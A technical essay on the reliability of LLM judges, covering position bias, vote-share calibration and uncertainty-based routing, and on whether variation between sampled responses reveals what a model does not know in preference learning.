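
Developers should also keep separate counts for each order. A judge that always picks the first response splits its eight votes four to four, and a judge that picks at random might do the same, so the combined share is 0.5 for both. But with the judge that always picks the first response, $y_1$ wins all four votes when shown first and none when shown second. A random judge would produce that pattern less than once in 200 tries.

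The effect varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning models tended to have smaller gaps but still had them. A judge can have a small gap and still reverse its verdicts often, if reversals favouring the first position cancel those favouring the second. So *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs and counted how often each judge contradicted itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so 25% of the time, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 44% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 76%. Some contradictions are due to chance, since each order got only one verdict, but 76% is more than random verdicts would produce even with ties allowed.

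A model can also prefer the second position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts for the two orders on 908 comparisons. Both verdicts favoured the summary shown second in 794 of these and the summary shown first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142 comparisons and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

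The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. The log-odds model implies the same, because a position effect of 1.5 can change which response is favoured only if the margin is smaller than 1.5. Unfortunately, classical uncertainty sampling selects exactly these close pairs for labelling.

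A reversal is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong, and checking for one takes only two calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with known correct answers. When a verdict stayed the same after the two responses were swapped, it was right 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% when it changed. The second range has to be near 50%, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders. The first range is more informative because it shows that 31% to 40% of the consistent verdicts were still wrong.

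Swapping the order also does not correct a preference for long responses, because that preference favours the same response in both orders. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows the error that remains when judges' preferences differ from people's. It compares pairs of systems over many prompts rather than repeating votes on one pair of responses, but the same formula applies. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, it measured how many verdicts it took to find the direction of that preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs, so these judges were less noisy than individual people. But Claude Opus 5.5 did not recover the human direction for eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16.

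### What does the share track?

The vote share converges to the judge's own output distribution for a particular prompt and temperature. In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature to zero reduced the minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although neither the responses nor people's opinions of them had changed. Using a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

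A comparison can be hard for different reasons, and the votes need not reveal which one applies:

| Comparison | Why it is hard | Possible votes | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proofs, one with a gap that the judge finds on some attempts | The judge's reasoning varies | 6 to 2 | More votes, or more careful reasoning |
| Two autumn poems, one rhymed, that divide readers evenly | People disagree | 8 to 0 for the rhymed one | Labels from many readers |
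| Two translations of a Swahili sentence with a word the judge has learned wrongly | The judge lacks knowledge | 8 to 0 for the wrong one | A dictionary, or a judge who knows Swahili |

Majority voting is most useful in the first case. If each attempt finds the gap with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks the wrong proof, a majority of 11 votes is right 92% of the time. The share of votes is still not a preference probability, because everyone who checked the proofs properly would choose the same one.

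In the second case, the judge applies the same taste each time, which would hide disagreement between people. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed 92% of the time when comparing two responses on a single attribute, but only 62% of the time on which response they preferred overall. Most of the cases had been included because of disagreement, so 62% is not a typical rate. The gap suggests that people often see the same differences but weigh them differently. Eight samples from a judge with one fixed set of weights would not reproduce that variety.

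If the judge guesses, the third case could also produce a four-to-four split. Whether variation is generally a sign of ignorance is a larger question, but a unanimous vote doesn't rule ignorance out.

Using several different judges adds other tastes and knowledge, but less than one would expect from their number. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, combined eight judges by majority vote. The panel was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

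### Comparing the estimates with labels

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested vote shares and stated confidence against a third method, the linear probe. A probe is a small linear model that reads the judge's internal activations, here at the last token in one of the middle layers. They trained it on 4,000 labelled comparisons to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct. For the vote share, they sampled ten verdicts at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the expected calibration error on human preferences, and J1 marks judges fine-tuned for the task:

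| Judge | Vote share of the majority verdict | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.065 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.310 | 0.188 | 0.066 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.039 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.069 | 0.195 | 0.072 |

The Llama judges were overconfident, because their votes agreed far more often than they were right. Qwen judges could be underconfident. On mathematics problems, Qwen 32B was right about 96% of the time, but its vote share had a calibration error of 0.29, so its votes must have split much more often than its accuracy warranted. A developer therefore needs some labels to know which correction a new judge requires.

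Radharapu and colleagues found little gain from sampling more than ten verdicts, and the judges tended to become more overconfident as the number grew. The upward bias of a small vote can't explain this increase, because that bias shrinks with more votes.

The probe's advantage is partly due to its training on 4,000 labels, half of them human preferences from the same collection, while the votes and stated confidence were used without correction. AUROC is a fairer test because rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, semantic entropy's from 0.54 to 0.67, and stated confidence's from 0.47 to 0.69. The probe therefore seems to improve mostly the scale of the confidence scores, rather than the ranking of which verdicts to distrust.

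The scale doesn't always transfer. On RewardBench, where most judges were right far more often, the probe was underconfident and had a higher calibration error than the vote share for five of the six judges in the table.

With labels, one can correct the vote share too. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that

$$\operatorname{logit} \hat p = a \operatorname{logit} \hat s + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit} s = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

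A unanimous vote has an infinite logit, so the developer first has to move it slightly towards 50%, for example by adding half a vote to each side. If labels show that unanimous verdicts are right only 75% of the time, the fitted curve can lower their confidence to about 75%. But every pair with the same vote share gets the same new probability, so the curve can't distinguish the Swahili translation from other pairs with unanimous votes.

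For an average over many comparisons, human labels can correct the bias more directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to estimate how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the first system, and how often it agrees when they prefer the second. If these rates are 80% and 70%, and the judge favours the first system in 55% of comparisons, then the first system's true win rate $\theta$ satisfies $0.8\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.55$, which gives 50%.

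*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies calibration to votes from different judges. Each vote gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight and contributes as much as one that is right 70% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed. After calibration, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping the five most accurate on all four sets of comparisons. On JudgeBench, the average negative log probability of the correct answer was 0.016 with all 38 judges and 0.019 with the five most accurate.

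A value of 0.016 means that the combined prediction typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%. The individual judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested on JudgeBench were right only 55% to 80% of the time. Pooling 38 judges would have to remove nearly all of those errors, so the size of the result needs independent confirmation. Li's proof that extra judges can't hurt assumes that the best way to combine their votes is known. The method combines different judges, so the result doesn't show that pooling repeated votes from one judge would help in the same way.

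### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A calibrated probability could also serve as the reward in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and outputs the probability that its final answer is correct, using a trained output layer instead of generating text. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", applied Platt scaling with 1,024 labels, and used the result as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They trained the policy with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a small difference in probability stays small.

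Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with a reward based on the actual answers (76.9%). Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points. On the policy's own solutions, the judge's calibration error was 0.074. Token probabilities from the language model it was built on, averaged and scaled in the same way, had an error of 0.141. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor report only partial evidence that the judge's better calibration led to a better policy than the token probabilities did.

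The judge was also poorly calibrated on problems that the policy mostly failed, where its average probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge comes from the company where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. Because its question has a right answer, the experiment shows that calibrated probabilities can be used to train a policy for correctness, but not whether the same approach works for preferences on which people disagree.

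### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A strong judge that reasons at length is too slow to compare every pair of responses during reinforcement learning, so routing uses it only where a faster model is unsure. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human comparisons and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. Their reward model reads both responses together and directly outputs the margin between them, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that arise when each response is given a separate reward.

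The uncertainty estimate involves no sampling. It comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation. The model turns a pair into a vector of features $\phi$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the training pairs left uncertain:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

The score $u$ is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and higher for less familiar pairs. The model divides its margin by $u$, so a margin of 2 with $u = 1.4$ becomes 1.43, and the predicted preference falls from 88% to 81%. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

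The score is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty, so the reward model would still judge a pair of equally good poems that resemble the training data, no matter how close its prediction is to 50%.

Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Reward model only | Random routing | Routing by uncertainty | Judge only |
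|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the uncertain pairs, 42.5% of the total, to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from judging every pair. It took 609 seconds instead of 1,113, a saving of 45%, even though 57.5% of the pairs skipped the judge. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, which suggests they were harder. On RM-Bench, which is designed to mislead models with differences in style, routing cut the time from 5,642 to 3,007 seconds but achieved only 69% of the possible improvement. The reward model must have made many of its mistakes there on pairs with low uncertainty.

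The benefit for the trained policy is less certain. When 18% of comparisons were sent to the judge during training, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing. But when about 6% of comparisons were routed at random, it won only 26.5%, less than with no routing. Better labels for a few random pairs should not make a policy worse, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

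## Does variation between samples show what a model does not know?

Choosing what to label by the variation between sampled responses makes sense if the following argument holds:

1. The model's output distribution reflects its beliefs, so the probability of an answer is the model's confidence in it.
2. The prompt has one best answer, so variation between responses is not legitimate variety.
3. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over several answers.
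4. Uncertainty about what to say matches uncertainty about what people prefer.

Therefore, a preference label is most informative for the prompts whose samples vary the most. Premise 3 also implies that the model has little left to learn where its samples agree.

Four prompts test the argument. One asks for a poem about autumn. Another asks what year a small village's railway station opened, which the model doesn't know. A third asks whether eating meat is wrong, and the policy gives the same balanced summary every time. The last asks which part of the tongue detects sweetness. The policy always answers "the tip", a common misconception, although taste buds all over the tongue detect it. Suppose that labellers check facts, and that the existing labels include many comparisons of poems but few on the other subjects. Leaving estimation errors aside, the two kinds of uncertainty are then:

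| Prompt | Spread over meanings | Epistemic uncertainty about the reward | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn poem | High | Low | No |
| Railway station | High | High for a right year against a wrong one | Yes |
| Eating meat | Near zero | High for a balanced summary against a firm position | No |
| Tongue | Near zero | High for the correct answer against the misconception | No |

The reward model hasn't yet learned how many readers prefer a summary to a firm position on the meat question. It could learn this from more labels, but readers will still disagree about the question however many labels a developer buys.

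Even the station question only partly supports the conclusion. If the policy gives ten years equal probability and one of them is right, exactly one of two samples is right only 18% of the time. Both are wrong 81% of the time, and in that case even a labeller who looks up the date can't teach the policy the right year by comparing them.

### Premise 1: the output distribution reflects beliefs

This premise can be tested for the station question. If the model gives many such answers a probability of 10% each, about a tenth of them should be right. A poem can't be right or wrong in that sense, so the probability of a particular poem isn't a belief about anything. The identical summaries about eating meat reflect how developers trained the policy to respond, not confidence in any moral view. The premise holds for the tongue question, but it doesn't help there because the output accurately reflects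 a false belief.

Muldrew and colleagues rely on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which mostly tested something other than variation between samples. In that paper, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that a model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated when it chose between lettered answers to multiple-choice questions. They say it is crucial that the model sees the options first. Otherwise it can split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither wording's probability shows how likely the model takes the answer to be. Calibration also got worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", and a policy trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated until they raised its temperature to 2.5.

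In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested predictive entropy, using 200 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On trivia, the questions that the 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly had lower entropy on average. On programming problems, however, entropy became worse at predicting success as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote a diverse set of correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that entropy is "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models. This is evidence against using entropy as Muldrew and colleagues do, at least where many different responses can be good.

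Beliefs should also be coherent, which is a separate matter from calibration. Suppose a prompt lists 50 flips of a biased coin and the model predicts the next one. Now let the model generate 25 more flips, adding each to the prompt, before it predicts again. One imagined sequence may push the prediction up and another may push it down. Averaged over many sequences, though, the prediction has to stay the same, because the imagined flips contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

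$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(Z_{n+k} \mid Z_{1:n+k-1}) \,\big|\, Z_{1:n}\big] = p(Z_{n+1} \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Here $Z_{1:n}$ are the observed flips, and the average is over the $k-1$ flips that the model generates. The predictions of every Bayesian who treats the order of the flips as irrelevant satisfy this equation.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. They also checked whether uncertainty shrinks as it should when the prompt contains more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

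Any approximation can be expected to fail to some degree. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate along a sequence, so a 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and argues that the practical question is how large the violations are.

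In *From Drift to Coherence*, a newer study using ordinary questions, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

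They also report better calibration once the probabilities have settled. Predictive entropy, however, is estimated from samples taken without any earlier answers in the prompt. If the settled probabilities better reflect the model's beliefs, these samples come from the wrong distribution.

### Premise 2: the prompt has one best answer

The premise holds for the station and tongue questions but not for the other two prompts. Ou and colleagues use storytelling as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since one prompt can have many equally valid responses. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is specialised technical facts. A policy's samples can vary widely in both cases.

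The problem also occurs outside creative writing. Kadavath and colleagues mention asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. There are 74 of these, so a model that knows them all and chooses evenly has an entropy of $\ln 74 \approx 4.3$ nats, while a model that knows only that 4 is composite, and always answers 4, has an entropy of zero.

One reply is to measure the legitimate variety and subtract it. For questions that are ambiguous, researchers have done this with clarifications. Take "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model first writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one about football and one about basketball. The model under test then answers each version several times. If $Y$ is the answer and $c$ is a clarification, the estimated ambiguity is

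$$A(x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

This quantity has the same form as the mutual information between a label and the reward model's weights, but with clarifications of the question in place of weights. Here it counts as aleatoric uncertainty, because a clearer question would remove that part of the variation. The remaining variation may be epistemic.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that the answers can distort this estimate. Suppose there are two clarifications, each equally likely:

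| Clarifications | The model's answers | $H(Y \mid x)$ | Average $H(Y \mid x,c)$ | Estimated ambiguity | True ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different meanings | A different, correct answer to each | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Two different meanings | The same guess for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two different meanings | A coin toss between the same two teams for both | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
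| Two wordings of one meaning | A different answer to each wording | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, the answers add nothing to what the clarifications show. In the middle rows, the model's ignorance hides the ambiguity. In the last row, the model's sensitivity to wording produces apparent ambiguity that isn't in the question. Nahum and colleagues prove a general version of each case.

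The paper's own method omits the answers. It generates clarifications in one call, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. In some versions, a model first estimates how plausible each group is. On three benchmarks of ambiguous text questions, image questions and database queries, the method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. But an AUROC of 0.633 isn't far above guessing, so a developer who subtracted this estimate from the total uncertainty would often subtract the wrong amount.

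The method also doesn't help with the poem, because Nahum and colleagues exclude clear questions that have many valid answers. A request for "a rhyming poem about falling leaves" is more specific than a request for a poem about autumn, but the responses still vary almost as much. Subtracting the entropy due to ambiguity would therefore leave nearly all of the poem's entropy, which would be mistaken for ignorance. With the meat question, the method can miss real ambiguity. "Wrong" might refer to animals, the climate or religious law, but if a policy gives the same summary under every clarification, the question will appear unambiguous.

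Detecting ambiguity may not require sampling. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a linear probe to recognise vague medical questions from a model's internal activations before the model answered. Asking for clarification when the probe flagged a question raised accuracy by an average of 9.48%. However, a language model created the vague questions by rewriting clear ones, so the probe may partly be detecting the style of the rewriting.

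### Premise 3: ignorance spreads probability

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) states the premise that a model's output distribution tends to be more uniform when the model doesn't know the answer to a difficult question. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy on factual questions, which supports this as a tendency. The station question fits the premise well, but the tongue question is a counterexample, and such cases are common enough to matter.

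Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. The semantic entropy is zero for every one of these questions, so its AUROC within the group is exactly 0.5. Yet many of the unanimous answers were wrong:

| Model | Questions | Unanimous but wrong | AUROC of semantic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese short-answer | 44.2% | 0.667 |
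| Qwen3-8B | English trivia | 24.9% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese short-answer | 23.0% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | English trivia | 14.1% | 0.658 |

Ma and colleagues write that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets, but this is true of only one of the four combinations. In the other three, at least three-quarters of these answers were right. Unanimity is therefore some evidence of knowledge, but how much depends heavily on the model and the questions.

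Bakman and colleagues' own definition of epistemic uncertainty shows why the premise can fail. They compare the model's next-token distribution $P$ with the distribution $P^*$ of an ideal model that knows everything there is to know:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) = \underbrace{H(P^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose the ideal model gives the right answer with certainty, and the answers are single tokens. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten years, including the right one, its entropy and epistemic uncertainty are both 2.3 nats. For the tongue question, suppose the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.99 and the correct answer 0.01. Its entropy is then only 0.06 nats, but its epistemic uncertainty is $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, twice as high as in the first example.

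This definition counts confident error as uncertainty, whereas the posterior over reward models does so only if some plausible reward models disagree with the error. The definition also requires access to an ideal model. Bakman and colleagues approximate one by imagining the same model with the best possible prompt. They then use internal activations and a small number of labelled examples to estimate how far the actual model is from this ideal. One general prompt couldn't supply every missing fact, so the method seems better suited to detecting when a model fails to use information it has than when it lacks the information. They test the method on questions whose answers are in a supplied text, where failing to use information is the more likely problem.

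Ma and colleagues' remedy, semantic energy, uses the raw scores, or logits, that the model computes before turning them into token probabilities. It averages the negative logits of the sampled tokens over a group of responses with the same meaning. The idea is that logits are larger on familiar material and converting them to probabilities discards this information. Suppose the only two possible tokens have logits of 10 and 8 for one question and 20 and 18 for another. Their probabilities are 88% and 12% for both questions, but the likelier token's energy is −10 for the first question and −20 for the second.

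The table shows that the logits contain some information about errors that the samples do not. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when the same constant is added to every logit, so the loss does not determine the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits resemble energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

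A score might predict a model's errors well only because some questions are hard for every model, not because it measures what that particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They trained each to predict whether it would answer a trivia question correctly. On questions that only A got right, A's average prediction was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, the averages were 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's predictions reflected its own knowledge, but the differences were only five to seven percentage points.

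Unanimous errors are worse for active learning than an ordinary gap in coverage. A developer who labels the 2% of prompts with the highest entropy each round will never select the tongue question. Selecting the same number at random would include it in about one round in fifty.

### Chained samples

A more ambitious reply is to separate ignorance from variety by letting the samples influence one another. Independent samples can't do this because, as Falck and colleagues point out, how much of the uncertainty is epistemic can be determined from the distribution of whole sequences of answers, but not from that of a single next answer.

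Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds short sequences. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to programs, and follows these steps:

1. Sample several responses to the original prompt.
2. Append a response to the prompt and ask the model for more responses.
3. Group the responses by meaning, and estimate how often each pair of groups occurs in a chain.
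4. Compute the mutual information between the responses in the chain.

For a chain of two responses, in groups $c_1$ and $c_2$, the last step is

$$I(c_1;c_2) = \sum_{c_1,\,c_2} p(c_1,c_2)\ln\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The result is zero if the first response has no effect on the second. The reasoning is that seeing another answer in the prompt won't change a model's response if it has learned the correct answer, but may influence it otherwise.

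This works under ideal conditions. Suppose a Bayesian model assigns equal probability to three possibilities, under which the answer is "yes" 90%, 50% or 10% of the time. The estimate is the mutual information between two successive answers, 0.094 nats. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.245 nats, as it was for the three reward models with the same predictions. The estimate can't exceed the true value, because the first answer helps predict the second only by providing evidence about which possibility is true. Longer chains of answers reduce the shortfall.

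But language models respond to earlier answers for other reasons too. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first:

| Effect of the earlier answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model repeats it 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| The model always gives the other answer | 0.69 |

Mutual information rises whether an earlier answer makes the model more or less likely to repeat it, so the model that always switches gets the highest score. A policy asked for another autumn poem will probably avoid repeating the first, and the method would count that alone as epistemic uncertainty. The tongue question scores zero because the policy gives the same answer with or without an earlier one. The method therefore assumes that the model treats earlier answers as evidence, that it doesn't copy or avoid them for any other reason, and that a lack of knowledge makes its answers vary.

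The code adaptation takes three samples per prompt and uses chains of length two. It treats a score of zero as a sign that the program is probably correct. With so few samples, that score may only mean that all three happened to fall into the same group.

A developer can extend this idea with the repeated answers that Kim and colleagues study, by running many long chains of randomly sampled answers to one question and recording the probabilities that each chain settles on. If the martingale property holds, variation between the chains' final probabilities is epistemic, and the randomness left within each final distribution is aleatoric. The uncertainty is then entirely aleatoric if every chain settles on 50%, as for a coin toss, and mostly epistemic if half settle near 95% and half near 5%, as for the two proofs.

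Copying can also produce this pattern. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The average chance of drawing red stays at 50%, so the process passes the martingale test. Yet the final share of red balls in any one run is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A language model that tends to repeat whatever is in its prompt would behave in much the same way, and the calculation would give a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Passing the martingale test therefore shows that the predictions are coherent, but not that the variation between chains comes from missing knowledge about the world.

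### Premise 4: uncertainty about what to say matches uncertainty about preferences

This premise is specific to preference learning, whereas the others apply to any use of sampling to detect ignorance. It can fail even if a developer measures the policy's uncertainty perfectly.

A policy can answer consistently even when the reward model was trained on nothing like its answer. Suppose supervised fine-tuning taught the policy one template for legal letters, and the preference labels include no letters. The spread across samples is near zero, but plausible reward models may score the template very differently. The meat question is a similar case. The autumn poem is the reverse, since the policy's responses vary greatly even though the labels already establish that readers are evenly split between good poems.

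In the earlier example of the last-layer Laplace approximation, the response with a feature that the labelled pairs didn't cover had ten times the reward uncertainty of the other response. A policy that always gave the more uncertain response would still have zero entropy.

The premise is more plausible for DPO, where the policy is also the reward model, so the same weights determine both. But $\beta$ changes the size of the uncertainty. Suppose three equally plausible policies choose the first of two answers 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and the reference policy chooses it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margins are 0.22, 0 and −0.22, so the policies predict that people prefer the first answer 55%, 50% and 45% of the time. The mutual information between the weights and the policy's answer is 0.245 nats, but between the weights and a preference label it is only 0.004 nats,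 so one label would barely help to choose between the policies.

The premise holds for the station question, provided that labellers check the answers and reward correct ones. If the model can't identify the correct year, it also can't predict which of two years these labellers will prefer. If labellers judge by style instead, the reward model can predict their choice without identifying the year the station opened. On the tongue question, labellers who share the misconception would prefer the wrong answer, and a reward model could predict that preference confidently and correctly.

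A better reason to choose prompts with high spread is that a comparison is informative only if the two responses differ. Every reward model gives two identical responses a margin of zero, so a label for them is useless however uncertain their shared reward is. If a policy gives one answer 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, two samples differ in about 4% of pairs, compared with half of pairs when the split is even. Some spread is therefore necessary for learning from a policy's own samples, whether or not it measures ignorance.

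This argument justifies drawing two responses and discarding the pair if they say the same thing, which is much simpler than ranking prompts by entropy. It also doesn't apply to discounting uncertain rewards during training, where a single response is enough. If a policy always gives the same answer, and that answer is unlike anything in the labels, its responses have zero spread even though this is when the reward most needs a discount.

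Because of the same limit, better uncertainty estimates wouldn't be enough for the tongue question. Even if a developer knew to select it, the policy would supply two responses with the same wrong answer, "the tip", and the labeller couldn't indicate the right one. The correction has to come from a response that the policy wouldn't write. Melikidze and colleagues' loop is more likely to include one because it takes its candidates from thirty language models.

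## How preference training reduces variation between samples

Preference training tends to make a policy's responses to the same prompt more alike, as in the tongue example, where the policy gives the same answer every time. This loss of variation during post-training (the stages after pre-training) is called diversity collapse. The policy's entropy falls whether it has learned that the alternatives were wrong or has only stopped writing them.

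### Why training concentrates probability

When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy gives nearly all its probability to the response with the highest reward, even if the margin is slight. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out that a slight majority among annotators is enough to create such a margin. They fine-tuned models towards one side of everyday questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. RLHF and DPO also shifted the models towards the trained side.

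The models also got worse at recognising which answer expressed the opposing view and at giving that answer when told to. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability but left the default answers mostly unchanged. A model's ability to recognise and express a view can therefore change while the spread of its samples stays much the same.

Probability also concentrates among responses with equal rewards. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that maximises the expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward, then the odds between two responses change during training as follows:

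$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose a policy writes two equally good poems with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and a bad poem with probability 0.3. Each good poem gets a reward of 1 and the bad one gets 0. The average reward is 0.7, so both good poems have an advantage of 0.3. But the first gets an update of 0.12 and the second 0.09, because each advantage is multiplied by the poem's current probability. By the time the bad poem's probability has fallen to 0.01, the good poems have probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.28. The first poem's share of the good ones has risen from 57% to 72%, although both have the same reward.

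In this idealised model, the policy eventually writes only one poem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, notes that the reward doesn't favour this result, since any mixture of good responses would earn as much. Sinha and colleagues say the collapse is inevitable and grows exponentially. In the example, though, the collapse slows as the bad poem disappears, because the advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty also counteracts the collapse, since the optimal policy then keeps the reference policy's odds between equally good responses.

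The labels can also favour some responses over equally good ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that are more probable under a base model (one with pre-training only), even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce this preference, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

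### Ten samples with one answer

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, contains the most detailed test of how this affects uncertainty estimates. Liu drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 for each of 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and put two responses in the same group if they shared enough two-character sequences. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, all ten samples formed one group on 40% of the questions.

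On those questions, as with the unanimous answers that Ma and colleagues studied, the entropy over groups had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for detecting errors. Token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token across a single response, had an AUROC of 0.603. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 and the entropy over groups had 0.548.

Liu then compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions:

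| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
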